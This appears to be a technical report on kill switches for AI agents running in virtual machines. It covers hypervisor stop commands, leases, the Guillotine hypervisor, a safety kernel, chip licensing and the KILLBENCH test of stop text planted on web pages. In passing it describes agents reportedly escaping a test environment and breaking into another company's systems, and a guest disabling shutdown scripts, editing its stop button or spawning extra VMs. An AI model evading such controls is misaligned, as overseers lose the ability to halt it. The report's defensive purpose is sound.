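# Kill switches for AI systems running in virtual machines: how they work, who may use them and what they cannot stop

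## What is a kill switch for an AI system in a virtual machine?

A kill switch is a device that halts a running system immediately. Factories have emergency-stop buttons, and nuclear reactors have rods that shut down the reaction. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) observe in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* that the ability to halt these processes lies outside the processes themselves. For an AI system, the term means any mechanism outside the system's reasoning that halts it, on command or when a set condition occurs. An AI system that runs inside a virtual machine (VM) is in one respect easy to halt, because another program on the same hardware already controls whether the VM runs.

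### The virtual machine and what surrounds it

Suppose a freight company rents a VM from a cloud provider and installs an AI agent on it. The agent reads customers' emails, books shipments and writes small programs to repair faults in the booking software. The trained model behind the agent runs on a third firm's servers.

A VM is a computer made of software. It has its own operating system and programs, which run much as they would on a physical computer. The physical computer underneath, together with the software that manages it, is the host, and whatever runs inside the VM is the guest. The hypervisor sits between host and guest. *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Hoffman, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as the program that controls the flow of instructions between the guests and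 the processor, memory, disk and network card. One host can run many guests, so the freight company's VM may share a physical machine with the VMs of strangers.

A virtual machine (VM) runs only while the hypervisor gives it processor time, so starting, pausing and stopping VMs are routine administrative tasks. NIST's *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018) lists them among a hypervisor platform's baseline functions, alongside saving snapshots of a VM and moving it to another host.

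The same document explains why it matters that this control sits outside the guest, although Chandramouli is discussing security monitoring software. A monitoring tool installed inside a VM depends on the guest's operating system, so an attack on that operating system also disables the tool, while a tool installed outside the VM does not have this weakness. The same reasoning applies to stopping an AI system. If the freight company's agent gained full control of its own operating system, it could delete a shutdown program stored there, but this would not give it control of the hypervisor. However, Chandramouli also calls VMs the biggest source of attacks on the hypervisor, because the two share the host's physical memory.

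The freight company gives its orders through the control plane, not directly to the hypervisor. The control plane is the set of accounts and interfaces that people or programs use to create, change and stop VMs. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how the control plane launches a VM by finding a physical host with room, attaching network and storage, and generating credentials. Once the VM is running, it belongs to the data plane, the part of a cloud service that does the customer's actual work. Microsoft's *Use the Azure SDK for Go for control plane operations* lists starting, stopping and deleting VMs among the control plane's jobs in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and states that every management operation requires an authenticated credential. Stopping the freight company's VM therefore requires the right credential, even in an emergency, and anyone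 who has it can stop the VM from anywhere.

AWS regards control planes as more complicated than data planes and statistically more likely to fail, so an order to stop a virtual machine goes through the less reliable part of the cloud, while the machine itself runs in the more reliable part. Many of Azure's management operations run in the background. Microsoft says a successful first reply means only that Azure has accepted the request, and the operation can still fail later, so whoever orders a stop has to check that the machine has stopped.

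A user can also shut down a VM through the data plane. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* gives the example of a user who connects to a running VM by Remote Desktop. That user could shut the machine down from within, but only if the guest still responds and nothing inside it blocks the command. A forced stop, which ends the VM from the host without relying on the guest, doesn't depend on either condition.

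### Where the model runs

"The AI" in the freight company's VM consists of an agent program, which is ordinary software running in the VM, and a model outside the VM that the program uses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The program assembles the user's request and other text into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns only text, which is either a final answer or a request for a "tool call", such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The program carries out any tool call, including those that change files, then adds the output to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

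The model server is the machine that runs the trained model. Users can change the address to which Codex sends its prompts, and according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), Codex can use any language model behind a compatible interface.

In the freight company's arrangement, the VM holds only the agent program, and the model runs on a separate server. Stopping the VM ends the loop because no program remains to carry out the next action or send the next prompt. The model server keeps handling other customers' requests, much as a website stays up when one visitor closes a browser. If the agent is built like Codex, the server does not need to store information about the task between requests, because the program sends the whole conversation each time.

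If the model's firm instead refuses the freight company's requests, the VM keeps running, and so do the agent program and any commands already under way. The program gets no new decisions unless somebody connects it to another firm's model. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) treats this as a general difficulty with AI agents, because many parties share control over them and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

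In the other arrangement, the VM also holds the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a copy of them, with software to run it, is a working model. A company uses this arrangement when it downloads an openly published model and runs it on rented machines. Stopping the VM then halts the model's computation along with the agent program, which is closer to what most people imagine a kill switch does. The weights remain on the disk, however, and a restart brings back the same model. Stopping one VM is also not always enough, because the most capable systems run across many computers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says of such systems, "There's no single plug to pull."

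Some newer services divide the system differently. Anthropic at first ran its hosted agents with everything in one container, a sealed compartment that resembles a VM but shares its machine's operating system. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* notes that in such a design, the run ended when the container failed. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the replacement, in which the agent program runs outside the container and the container only runs the model's code. If the container fails, the program reports an error to the model, and if the model tries again, a fresh container can start. The agent program is replaceable too, because a log of the session is kept outside it and a new copy can read the log and resume from the last event. This is sensible protection against crashes, but it also means that if somebody halts only the container, the system handles it as another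 crash. To stop the work, they would have to halt the agent program and keep a new copy from starting.

### A switch and an instruction

A message telling the model to stop is not a kill switch, because the model processes it like any other text and might not stop.

Lee and colleagues built a test called KILLBENCH to measure how often text on a web page makes an AI agent halt. The agents carry out harmful tasks on websites, such as harvesting personal data, and the second page each agent visits contains text meant to stop it. The researchers call this text an "external" kill switch because it comes from outside the model and its servers. This report classes it as an instruction because it works only if the model complies.

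Researchers tested four kinds of text meant to halt an agent, using 550 harmful prompts on several models. The most effective text, produced by an automated search, immediately halted an average of 47.1 per cent of runs, excluding those in which the model had already refused on its own. A handwritten command halted 46.3 per cent, and a legal warning citing computer-crime statutes halted 22.6 per cent. Results varied widely. One combination of model and text reached 98 per cent, while Gemma 4, an open model from Google, averaged 8.9 per cent across all four texts. Instructing the agent in advance to disregard such signals could also weaken the effect. On Grok 4.3, this reduced the best text's immediate halts from 71 to 31 per cent of all runs.

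The stopping text also halted harmless agents. On 250 legitimate tasks, an agent using GPT-5.2 succeeded 78.7 per cent of the time with no stopping text on the page, 22 per cent with the best text, and under 1 per cent with the handwritten command. Each figure comes from a single run of the test, which showed the text to every agent that had not already refused. Halting rates would presumably be lower on the open web, where an agent might never load the page containing the text.

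Such text is still useful to the owner of a website that a stranger's agent is visiting, who has no access to the stranger's VM and may have no other way to stop the agent. The freight company and its cloud provider are better placed because they have access to the VM running the company's agent. TechTarget, a trade publication, advises businesses to keep the kill switch outside the model's reasoning loop because it expects an agent that can ignore a stop command to do so. Lee and colleagues' results contradict that prediction, since many agents did stop. The advice is still sound, because a switch that works about half the time, and hardly ever on some models, is a poor safeguard.

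A stop button built into the agent program falls between the two. It works whether or not the model complies, because the program stops sending prompts and running commands. But the program runs the model's commands in its own VM, and Bolin notes that those commands can modify the local environment. Unless something prevents it, they could modify the button too. A stop ordered through the hypervisor avoids that problem.

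Vendors use "kill switch" more loosely, for tools that take away what an agent needs but leave the machine running. MuleSoft, a Salesforce business, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, Axios reports, blocks the credentials an agent depends on, for anything from a single request to a whole company account. The block works outside the model's reasoning and stops the agent from getting into other systems, but it does not in itself end the program.

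### Owner, operator and developer

Three parties can interrupt the freight company's agent, each in a different way. The company is the owner, the party entitled to the AI system and its work, and it can order a stop through its cloud account. The cloud provider is the operator, the party that runs the host machines and their control plane, and it can end the VM from the host. The developer is the firm that trained the model and serves it, and it can refuse to answer the agent program's requests.

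The roles often overlap. A company with its own data centre is both owner and operator, with its infrastructure team doing the operator's job. With Anthropic's hosted agents, the developer also controls the agent program, and often the machines where the agent's code runs. Such overlaps leave open the question, raised in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT gets to use the kill switch once AI is embedded in a company's business software.

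The meaning of "operator" varies by source. Some AI developers use it for the business that deploys their model, which in the example would be the freight company, called the owner here. The EU's AI Act uses it more broadly, to cover providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems, among others. Scarfone and colleagues use it for the person who runs the virtualization software. A rule that "the operator must be able to stop the system" could therefore place the duty on different parties, depending on who wrote it.

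### Why the subject became pressing in 2026

Kill switches for AI became a political issue in the summer of 2026, after two events. In June Anthropic withdrew its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all users after a US government order, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. Two days later, IT Brew reports, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to halt them; a Senate bill with an "emergency button" followed in September. Binding requirements about stopping AI systems had been rare before then. Perez found them in only seven of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed. He also had two language models classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in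 about 80 per cent of the 1,213 that he retained, nobody stopped the system. That share probably overstates the failure, because a stop that comes early enough to prevent harm may never enter a database of harms. Where a stop was possible but absent, agents mostly lacked a technical means of being stopped, while in cases of harm involving information or money, the missing element was mostly legal authority.

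The rest of this report covers how a host stops a virtual machine, whether permission to run should expire by default, what keeps running after a stop, and whether a switch can act before the AI system does. It also covers whether designers can make models accept shutdown and what models have done when they faced it. The remaining sections discuss who should hold the switch, whether the operator can override the owner, when a government can order a stop, and how far anyone can rely on a switch to work.

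## How does a host stop a virtual machine, and how should the switch be built?

A host can slow a virtual machine, freeze it, disconnect it, ask it to shut down, or end it outright. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise developers of AI agents to provide a similar graded set of interventions, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination, in a report on agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities. The report leaves each deployer to decide how serious a problem justifies each step.

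The steps differ in whether they need the guest's help and in what they leave behind for investigators.

| Means | Needs the guest's help? | Memory | Disk | Network connections | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | No | Still changing | Still changing | Open but slow | The agent can still alter it |
| Pausing | No | Frozen | No new writes from the guest | Silent, so the far end may give up | Best preserved |
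| Cutting the network | No | Still changing | Still changing | Broken | The agent can still alter it |
| Revoking credentials | No | Still changing | Still changing | Open, but other services refuse requests | The agent can still alter it |
| Orderly shutdown | Yes | Lost | Survives, with files properly closed | Closed | The disk survives, after the guest's last changes |
| Forced stop | No | Lost | Survives, perhaps without the latest writes | Broken | The disk survives, roughly as it stood |
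| Power off | No | Lost for every guest on the host | As for a forced stop | Broken for every guest | As for a forced stop |

Most of the commands below come from QEMU, libvirt and EC2. QEMU is an open-source program that runs VMs on Linux, usually with a component called KVM. Administrators often control QEMU through the libvirt toolkit. EC2 is the AWS service that rents out VMs.

### From throttling to power off

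libvirt's *VIRSH(1)*, the manual for libvirt's command-line tool, lists commands that cap the disk and network traffic of a running VM. A cap slows the agent while somebody works out what it is doing, but an agent that leaks a password needs to send only a few bytes. Both commands also contain a trap. A limit of zero means no limit, so an administrator who types zero to block all traffic removes the cap instead.

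To pause a VM, the hypervisor stops giving it processor time. The guest can't counteract the pause because none of its code is running. In QEMU's *qmp commands*, "stop" pauses the machine and "cont" resumes it. While the VM is frozen, libvirt can copy its memory to a file, in which investigators may find the agent's latest prompts and the commands it was running. libvirt also has a suspend command, but it works only with a helper program running inside the guest, so it is the wrong tool for an untrusted guest. The drawback of a pause is that it is easy to undo, and a resumed agent carries on from the next instruction.

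The host can also disconnect the guest from the network. libvirt's *virsh* tool can turn off a VM's network link from outside the VM, which has much the same effect as unplugging a cable. For the freight company, this stops outgoing email and cuts the agent program off from the model. But commands already running continue, and one of them might be deleting files. If the VM held the model's weights, the agent could also keep making decisions.

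Revoking the agent's credentials is more selective, because the email and booking systems reject its requests while the company's staff can still connect to the VM and inspect it. However, the agent keeps its access to any system missing from the company's list of what it can log in to, and some access tokens keep working until they expire unless each service checks for revocation. MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch", described earlier, is an example of this method.

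An orderly shutdown is the first step on the list that needs the guest's help. On EC2, the default stop sends the guest a signal equivalent to pressing its power button, and the guest's operating system then stops its services and switches off. According to AWS's *How EC2 instance stop and start works*, EC2 forces a hard shutdown if the guest hasn't finished within a few minutes, and customers can't change this time limit. A guest that ignores the signal can therefore delay the stop by only a few minutes. During that time, the guest runs its own shutdown scripts, which an agent in control of the operating system could have rewritten.

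The same request can have different effects elsewhere. QNX makes an operating system and a hypervisor for embedded machines such as cars. Its *Shutting down guests* (2024) explains that Linux guests on the hypervisor respond to the power button but guests running QNX's own system do not, and that a second signal ends the VM in either case. ARM processors have no standard power button, so even the first signal, which is meant to let the guest shut itself down, ends the VM at once unless someone has written special software for the guest.

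Libvirt's command for a forced stop is "destroy", which immediately ends the VM and releases its resources, according to IBM's *destroy*. With the "graceful" option, the command first tries to end the VM cleanly and uses force only if the VM doesn't respond in reasonable time. Berrange, in *what does "virsh destroy" really*, aptly compares a forced stop to pulling out the power plug. Despite the command's name, he expects the guest to start again normally afterwards, because modern file systems keep a journal from which they can recover. He puts the chance at 99 per cent, but this is an offhand estimate on a mailing list.

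Customers stopping a VM on EC2 used to wait by default while the guest attempted an orderly shutdown. AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports skipping the operating system shutdown* (2025) introduced an option to skip that step, intended for customers who have a second machine ready to take over and want the first one stopped quickly. The option is equally useful against a guest that might misuse the delay. However, it is easy to pick the wrong stop method. AWS's *Methods for stopping an instance* lists four, and the one called "force stop" begins with an ordinary stop and uses force only if the machine gets stuck. To stop the guest without warning and be sure that it stops, the customer has to choose the method that combines force with skipping the shutdown. The guest may then lose data that it had not yet written to disk. AWS says that in rare cases, writes reach the disk or other shared resources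 after the stop.

The last resort is to cut the host's power, which makes sense when an operator no longer trusts the hypervisor. This stops every VM on the host, including those of other customers, so a cloud provider would probably not let one customer order it. If an administrator has set libvirt to start the agent's VM whenever the host boots, the agent will come back when power is restored.

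The names of these commands can mislead, so anyone who writes emergency instructions should use them carefully. In QEMU, "stop" means pause. In libvirt, "destroy" leaves the disk intact and the VM ready to start again. In EC2, "terminate" sounds milder than "destroy", but AWS's *StopInstances* notes that it automatically deletes the VM's disk volumes, whereas "stop" keeps them. An employee who terminates the freight company's VM in a panic may erase the best record of what the agent did.

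### Why a forced stop can damage hardware

QNX warns much more sternly than Berrange does. On its hypervisor, each VM is a single host program called qvm. The edition of QNX's *Shutting down guests* for an older version of the hypervisor tells administrators never to end qvm with SIGKILL, a signal that ends a program without letting it react. QNX compares this to killing a driver in the middle of an input or output operation, and says it may leave the hardware in an unrecoverable state.

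A driver is the software that gives a device its instructions. Normally the host runs the real drivers and the guest uses only imitation devices, so the host can finish or cancel an operation after the guest has stopped. Some VMs instead control a physical device directly, which is called pass-through, and the driver runs inside the guest. If such a VM stops abruptly while the device is copying data into memory, the software that would have received the result or reset the device no longer exists. The device may hang, or it may keep copying with no driver to control it.

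QNX therefore makes whoever ends a VM responsible for stopping its passed-through devices. It recommends the gentler signals, which imitate pressing the power button, and warns that a guest may restart with a corrupt file system.

This poses little risk to the freight company, because its agent uses only the virtual disk and network that the cloud provides. The risk is greater for a VM that holds a model's weights, because it often has a graphics processor passed through to it, and greater still for one that controls a warehouse crane. QNX is describing its own hypervisor, but the same problem can arise wherever the guest runs the device's driver.

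### Stop categories from industry

Engineers who build factory machines have long had to choose between a fast stop and a tidy one. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the parts that move the machine, which then coasts to rest. In a category 1 stop, the machine brakes under control and loses power once it has stopped. In a category 2 stop, the machine also brakes under control but keeps its power afterwards. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

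The categories correspond fairly well to ways of stopping a VM. A forced stop resembles category 0. EC2's default stop resembles category 1, because the host gives the guest time to shut itself down and then ends it anyway. A pause is closest to category 2, since the machine is at rest but could start again at any moment. By the standard's reasoning, a pause is a good first response but should not be the final one.

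The comparison fails in two places, and both affect the design of a switch. A category 1 stop relies on the machine's own controls to do the braking, and a lathe's controls don't deliberately resist. In a VM, the guest carries out its own shutdown, and the agent may control the guest. An orderly shutdown therefore suits maintenance and accidental malfunctions, but a guest that may be hostile calls for a forced stop.

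A forced stop takes processor time away from the VM but does not cut power to the equipment the VM controls. A crane, for example, may continue with its last command, so it needs its own emergency stop. The system is in a safe state only once the crane has stopped too, because a safe state means that the halted system and whatever depends on it do no further harm.

### Rules for building the switch

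The switch should be outside the guest, for the reasons given in the first section. Bengio and colleagues cite a case study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that recommends running kill switches on a control plane separate from the agent, where the agent can't tamper with them. This separation gives little protection if the guest holds credentials for the control plane. Suppose the freight company lets its agent create VMs to test repairs to the booking software. The agent could then start a second VM that would keep running after the first was stopped. The guest should therefore hold no control-plane credentials. If the agent needs test machines, a separate program should create them on request and keep a list of them.

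Automatic restart has to be turned off before anyone stops, pauses or disconnects a VM. Cloud customers often put VMs in a group managed by software that replaces any machine that fails, and this software treats a deliberate stop as a failure. AWS says its version, Auto Scaling, replaces any VM that isn't running and any running VM that fails its status checks. Cutting the network or pausing the machine could start a new copy of the agent before the company has ordered a stop.

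After requesting a stop, somebody has to check that it worked, because a cloud provider can accept the request and still fail to carry it out. An EC2 machine passes through "stopping" before it reaches "stopped", and an agent can still act during "stopping". On a KVM host, an administrator can query libvirt for a VM's state and the reason for it, which distinguishes a VM that somebody stopped from one that crashed. The check should use the state reported by the host or the cloud provider, because a guest could falsely report its own shutdown.

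Saving evidence conflicts with stopping a machine quickly. A stop erases memory, which may contain the only copy of the agent's latest instructions. EC2's four stop methods don't include a pause, but AWS's *StopInstances* describes hibernation, which preserves memory. Hibernation works only on machines that the customer has enabled for it, so the customer has to decide in advance whether to enable it. If hibernation fails, the machine shuts down normally. Keeping a running log on another machine reduces how much evidence a forced stop destroys.

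Finally, people have to practise using the switch. AWS sells a testing service that shows customers how their software responds when a VM stops and starts. A kill switch drill should also include a guest that ignores the power button, an employee who lacks the right password, and a replacement group that somebody forgot to turn off, because shutting down a healthy machine doesn't reveal these faults.

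A widely used safeguard is the watchdog, a timer that the guest must keep resetting. QNX lets a guest run with one, and the host can end the VM immediately if the guest fails to reset it. This catches a guest that has crashed, but not an agent misbehaving on a healthy operating system, because the guest would keep resetting the timer. A lease, covered in the next section, avoids this weakness because somebody outside the guest has to renew it.

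### A stop, step by step

Suppose an employee of the freight company notices that the agent has started sending customers' address lists to an unfamiliar recipient. The VM runs on EC2, in a group that automatically replaces failed machines. The company could take the following steps.

1. Turn off automatic replacement for the group.
2. Cut the VM's network connection, and revoke the agent's access to the email and booking systems. Cutting the connection ends the leak from this machine. Revoking access also covers any copy of the passwords that has already left it.
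3. Hibernate the VM, if the company enabled this in advance, so that the contents of memory survive. If the hibernation succeeds, the machine is off and step 4 is unnecessary.
4. Otherwise, force the stop and skip the guest's shutdown. The employee should have the command-line instruction ready, because AWS lets users of its web console force a stop only when the machine is already stopping.
5. Wait until the cloud lists the machine as stopped, check that no replacement has started, and look for late writes to the disk.
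6. Copy the disk before anyone starts the VM again, and do not terminate the VM.
7. Go through the emails and bookings that the agent had already sent, which no stop can recall.

On its own KVM host, the company could pause the virtual machine and copy its memory instead of carrying out step 3, which would give it better evidence and rely less on the guest. If step 2 failed and the addresses kept leaking, the employee should go straight to step 4 and accept the loss of memory. It is better to agree on that priority in writing beforehand than during the leak.

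### Guillotine, a hypervisor for hostile AI

All of this assumes that the hypervisor works, but isolation can fail. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for models so dangerous that ordinary isolation would not be enough. It is designed for the machines that run the model itself, so in the freight company's arrangement it would contain the developer's model server, not the company's VM.

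An ordinary processor runs the guest and the hypervisor on the same cores (the units that carry out instructions), and both may leave traces in the hardware they share. Guillotine gives each its own cores. The model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor's cores can pause a model core, read and change its contents, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power. To use a network card or disk, the model must write a request into a shared area of memory, and the hypervisor checks the request before passing it on.

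The design has six isolation levels. At the first, "standard", the model works normally under these restrictions. "Probation" limits its inputs and outputs or adds logging. "Severed" cuts all its channels to the outside but leaves its cores on so that investigators can examine its memory. As with an ordinary VM, most of the evidence is available at this stage, just before the power goes off. "Offline" powers everything down and physically disconnects the cables in a way that staff can reverse. "Decapitation" damages the cables, so staff must replace them before the model can run again. "Immolation" destroys the equipment by fire, flooding or other means. The kill switches carry out the last three levels.

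Seven administrators control the isolation levels. Three of them can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five. Mickens and colleagues chose these numbers in case a model manipulates some of the administrators. A model would need five allies to have its restrictions relaxed, and also five to prevent tighter ones, since with only four, the remaining three could still tighten them. However, this also means any three administrators can shut the system down, for good reasons or bad. The hypervisor software can tighten the isolation by itself but never relax it. It also exchanges regular signals with the administrators' console, and if either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline.

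Mickens and colleagues proposed Guillotine at a workshop, but they have not built it or measured its speed, and it would need processors that nobody currently sells. They acknowledge that it would make models more expensive to run, so they want regulation to require it and legal protection for firms that comply. The biggest gap is the detector for dangerous behaviour. Guillotine supplies the detector with information and acts on its output, but the paper treats the detector as a black box and only sketches how one might work. Without a good detector, Guillotine's excellent switches would depend on people noticing the danger in time.

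### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes an existing program, separate from the AI system, that must approve every consequential action before the system can carry it out. Its kill switch makes it refuse all of them. This doesn't stop the machine, so the AI system can keep computing, but it can't do anything that needs approval. The effect is rather like revoking all the system's credentials at once.

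Dobrin and Chmiel require four properties of such a control. It runs in a separate process, which the AI system can't modify. It sits on the only path between the system and its actions, so the system can't bypass it. If the control fails or gives an unreadable answer, the action does not go ahead, and the AI system won't start without it. Finally, it keeps a signed log that outsiders can check, using a key that the control does not hold. They call the holder of that key the "operator", meaning the party that deploys the AI system, which this report calls the owner.

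The main test used a copy of a working system that modifies its own components. Dobrin and Chmiel replaced its normal behaviour with an adversary built to escape, which attempted 1,000 modifications. The kernel blocked all 704 that targeted the safety-critical core and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the kill switch on, it blocked a further 300 modifications, including 91 harmless ones. In a separate series of 6,240 requests, including some with forged or replayed permissions, no attack succeeded.

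These are good results, but they come from the makers. All 704 attempts came from one adversary using methods its designers had thought of, and a real attacker needs only one method that they missed. Because the attempts were not independent random samples, the lack of failures does not support the usual statistical conclusion, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 0.4 per cent. Dobrin and Chmiel say that the result covers only the kinds of attack they tested. They also assumed that the adversary could not read the owner's signing key or alter certain settings, and they did not confirm that the changes the kernel allowed took lasting effect. No outside team has yet attacked a live installation at their request.

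The paper also offers a mathematical proof that the control refuses when it should. Part of the proof concerns a model of the program, and the rest covers only one small function in the real program. That function decides whether a request may proceed after the kernel has been failing to answer, and it has only twelve possible combinations of inputs. Proving it correct is worthwhile, but the code that signs permissions, keeps the log and applies the rules has only been tested. An attacker can also overload the kernel. The AI system then loses its permission to act, which keeps the freight company's customer data safe but disrupts its shipments.

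A kill switch that passed its tests before installation may still behave differently afterwards. When Dobrin and Chmiel rewrote the kernel in another programming language, they checked samples of its behaviour before release. They then began checking the full set against the live system every day, and the first check found nine differences that the samples had missed.

Commercial products that control AI agents have appeared quickly in 2026, mostly with less published evidence. Dobrin and Chmiel compare their kernel with Galileo Agent Control and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, both of which check an agent's actions from inside the agent's own process. Neither product can intervene if the agent takes a route where no developer has placed a check. Dobrin and Chmiel work for a company with a rival design, so their comparison deserves some caution, although they credit both products with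 richer rules and better monitoring than their own. A buyer should treat a maker's claims about its kill switch as unverified until an independent team has tried to get past the switch.

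## Should an AI system run until it is stopped, or stop unless it is renewed?

Every method in the previous section works only if somebody notices the trouble and sends a stop order that arrives. Perez shows how this can fail even with a simple switch. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

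A lease reverses the default by stopping the machine unless somebody renews its permission to run. Trains have long used a similar device, the dead man's handle, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. The drawback is that the machine also stops when a renewal fails for an innocent reason.

### Who resets the timer

Leases build on two older devices, the heartbeat and the watchdog. A heartbeat is a short message that one program sends another at regular intervals to show that it is still working. The watchdog from the previous section acts when these messages stop, but a misbehaving agent can keep sending them. With a lease, a separate renewal service decides whether the VM may continue, and the host pauses or ends the VM when the permission runs out.

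Like the switch, the timer has to be outside the guest, where the agent can't delete it or set its clock back. The host should count elapsed seconds rather than rely on the date, so that a wrong clock can't lengthen the lease. A VM that restarts, or resumes from a saved copy, should begin with no lease. Otherwise somebody could restore the VM with whatever time was left when it was saved.

The guest must also not be able to forge a renewal, so the renewal service signs each one with a private key. The host checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't create signatures. The guest could still record a genuine renewal and send it again later, so the host puts a new random number, called a nonce, in each request and accepts only a renewal that contains it.

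These rules are hard to follow on rented machines because the freight company doesn't control the hypervisor. Unless its cloud provider offers such a timer, the company has to run one elsewhere that orders a forced stop when the lease expires. That order goes through the control plane and can fail like any other. Expiring credentials are a better substitute. If the agent's credentials for the email system, the booking system and the model expire every few minutes, those services will refuse its requests once renewal stops, without anyone sending an order, although the VM itself keeps running.

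How much protection a lease gives depends on how renewals are decided. If the renewal service approves every request until an employee intervenes, the lease protects against a lost stop order but not against an inattentive employee. Having a person approve each renewal would work for daily leases, but if leases were very short, people would soon approve them without looking. A sensible compromise is to renew automatically only while certain checks succeed, for example that the monitoring system is working and the agent's outgoing email is below a set limit.

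OpenAI made a narrower change to the default after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios, a monitoring system alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule applies only after an alarm, and a person still has to pause the activity. OpenAI says it wants shutdown to become fully automatic for severe problems.

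### A 60-second lease

Suppose the freight company moves the agent to its own host and gives the VM a 60-second lease, which the host tries to renew every 15 seconds. (These figures are invented.) Each successful renewal resets the timer to 60 seconds. If the renewal at noon succeeds but the next three attempts fail, the VM stops at 12:01, 60 seconds after its last renewal. If an employee tells the service to refuse further renewals, the VM stops between 45 and 60 seconds later. A forced stop is faster when it works, so the company should keep both methods.

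Now suppose that each attempt fails one time in a hundred, independently of the others. The chance that three given attempts all fail is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the host makes 5,760 attempts a day. One machine would stop by mistake about once every six months, and a company with 1,000 machines would have five or six mistaken stops a day.

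The table shows how other settings would work for 1,000 machines with the same failure rate.

| Lease | Time between attempts | Failures in a row that end the lease | Mistaken stops across 1,000 machines | Service outage that stops every machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 15 seconds | 3 | 5 or 6 a day | 45 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 | 1 in about 3 years | 50 seconds |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 3 | 1 in about 10 days | 45 minutes |
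| 1 day | 6 hours | 3 | 1 in about 8 months | 18 hours |

Trying to renew every 10 seconds instead of every 15 almost eliminates mistaken stops, but only if the failures are independent. They usually aren't, because all the machines depend on the same renewal service. With the original settings, a 45-second outage of that service makes every machine fail three attempts in a row, and all 1,000 stop within a minute of the outage starting.

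A low failure rate doesn't prevent this. If the service is down for one hour a year and otherwise works perfectly, only one attempt in 8,760 fails. That is far better than one in a hundred, but the company still loses all its machines at once every year. The length of the longest outage matters more than the average failure rate.

A second renewal service in another data centre would help if either service could renew the lease on its own, but an attacker who wanted to keep the agent running would then need to capture only one of them. A longer lease would also get the machines through an outage, but it would give a runaway agent the same extra time. To limit the damage from a mistaken shutdown, the company can have the host pause the VM when the lease expires and force a stop only if no renewal arrives within, say, an hour. A short outage then delays the work but doesn't erase the VM's memory.

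Leases therefore suit systems that can stop safely at any moment and could do serious harm if nobody could reach them. The freight company's agent qualifies, since a mistaken stop only delays some bookings. A VM that controls a warehouse crane does not, unless the crane can come to rest safely by itself.

### Operating licences for chips

People who control the host can evade a lease that the host enforces, and they may want to if, for example, they smuggled the hardware. Some researchers therefore want the processor to enforce the lease instead.

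The proposal dates from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its main near-term purpose was to enforce US export controls on AI chips. Each chip would contain a security module that blocks it from operating without an up-to-date licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The paper compares this to the product licences that unlock commercial software. A chip licence would apply to the specialised chips in the developer's model servers, so it could cut the freight company's agent off from its model but would not stop the company's VM.

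*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a more detailed design. Petrie chose a dead man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. A single security module would give attackers one target, so he spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block works as follows.

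1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, and the chip sends it to the authority that issues licences, probably through whoever owns the chip.
3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
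5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts a small but essential part of the chip, such as a switch that routes data, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

Petrie measures the lease in operations instead of seconds, so there is no clock to tamper with. He also treats everything outside the block as untrusted, including the rest of the chip, for the same reason that a VM's timer should be outside the guest. He estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about half a per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. To use a chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits around them, and repeat this for each additional chip.

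Some of the components already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the H100 accepts only signed firmware (the software built into a device) and can prove its configuration to an outside party. Intel's On Demand product unlocks processor features under licence. According to Ansari, a report from the research institute RAND likens this product to a scheme in which a chip would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance once its licence expired. Fist (2024) cites a November 2023 demonstration in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model.

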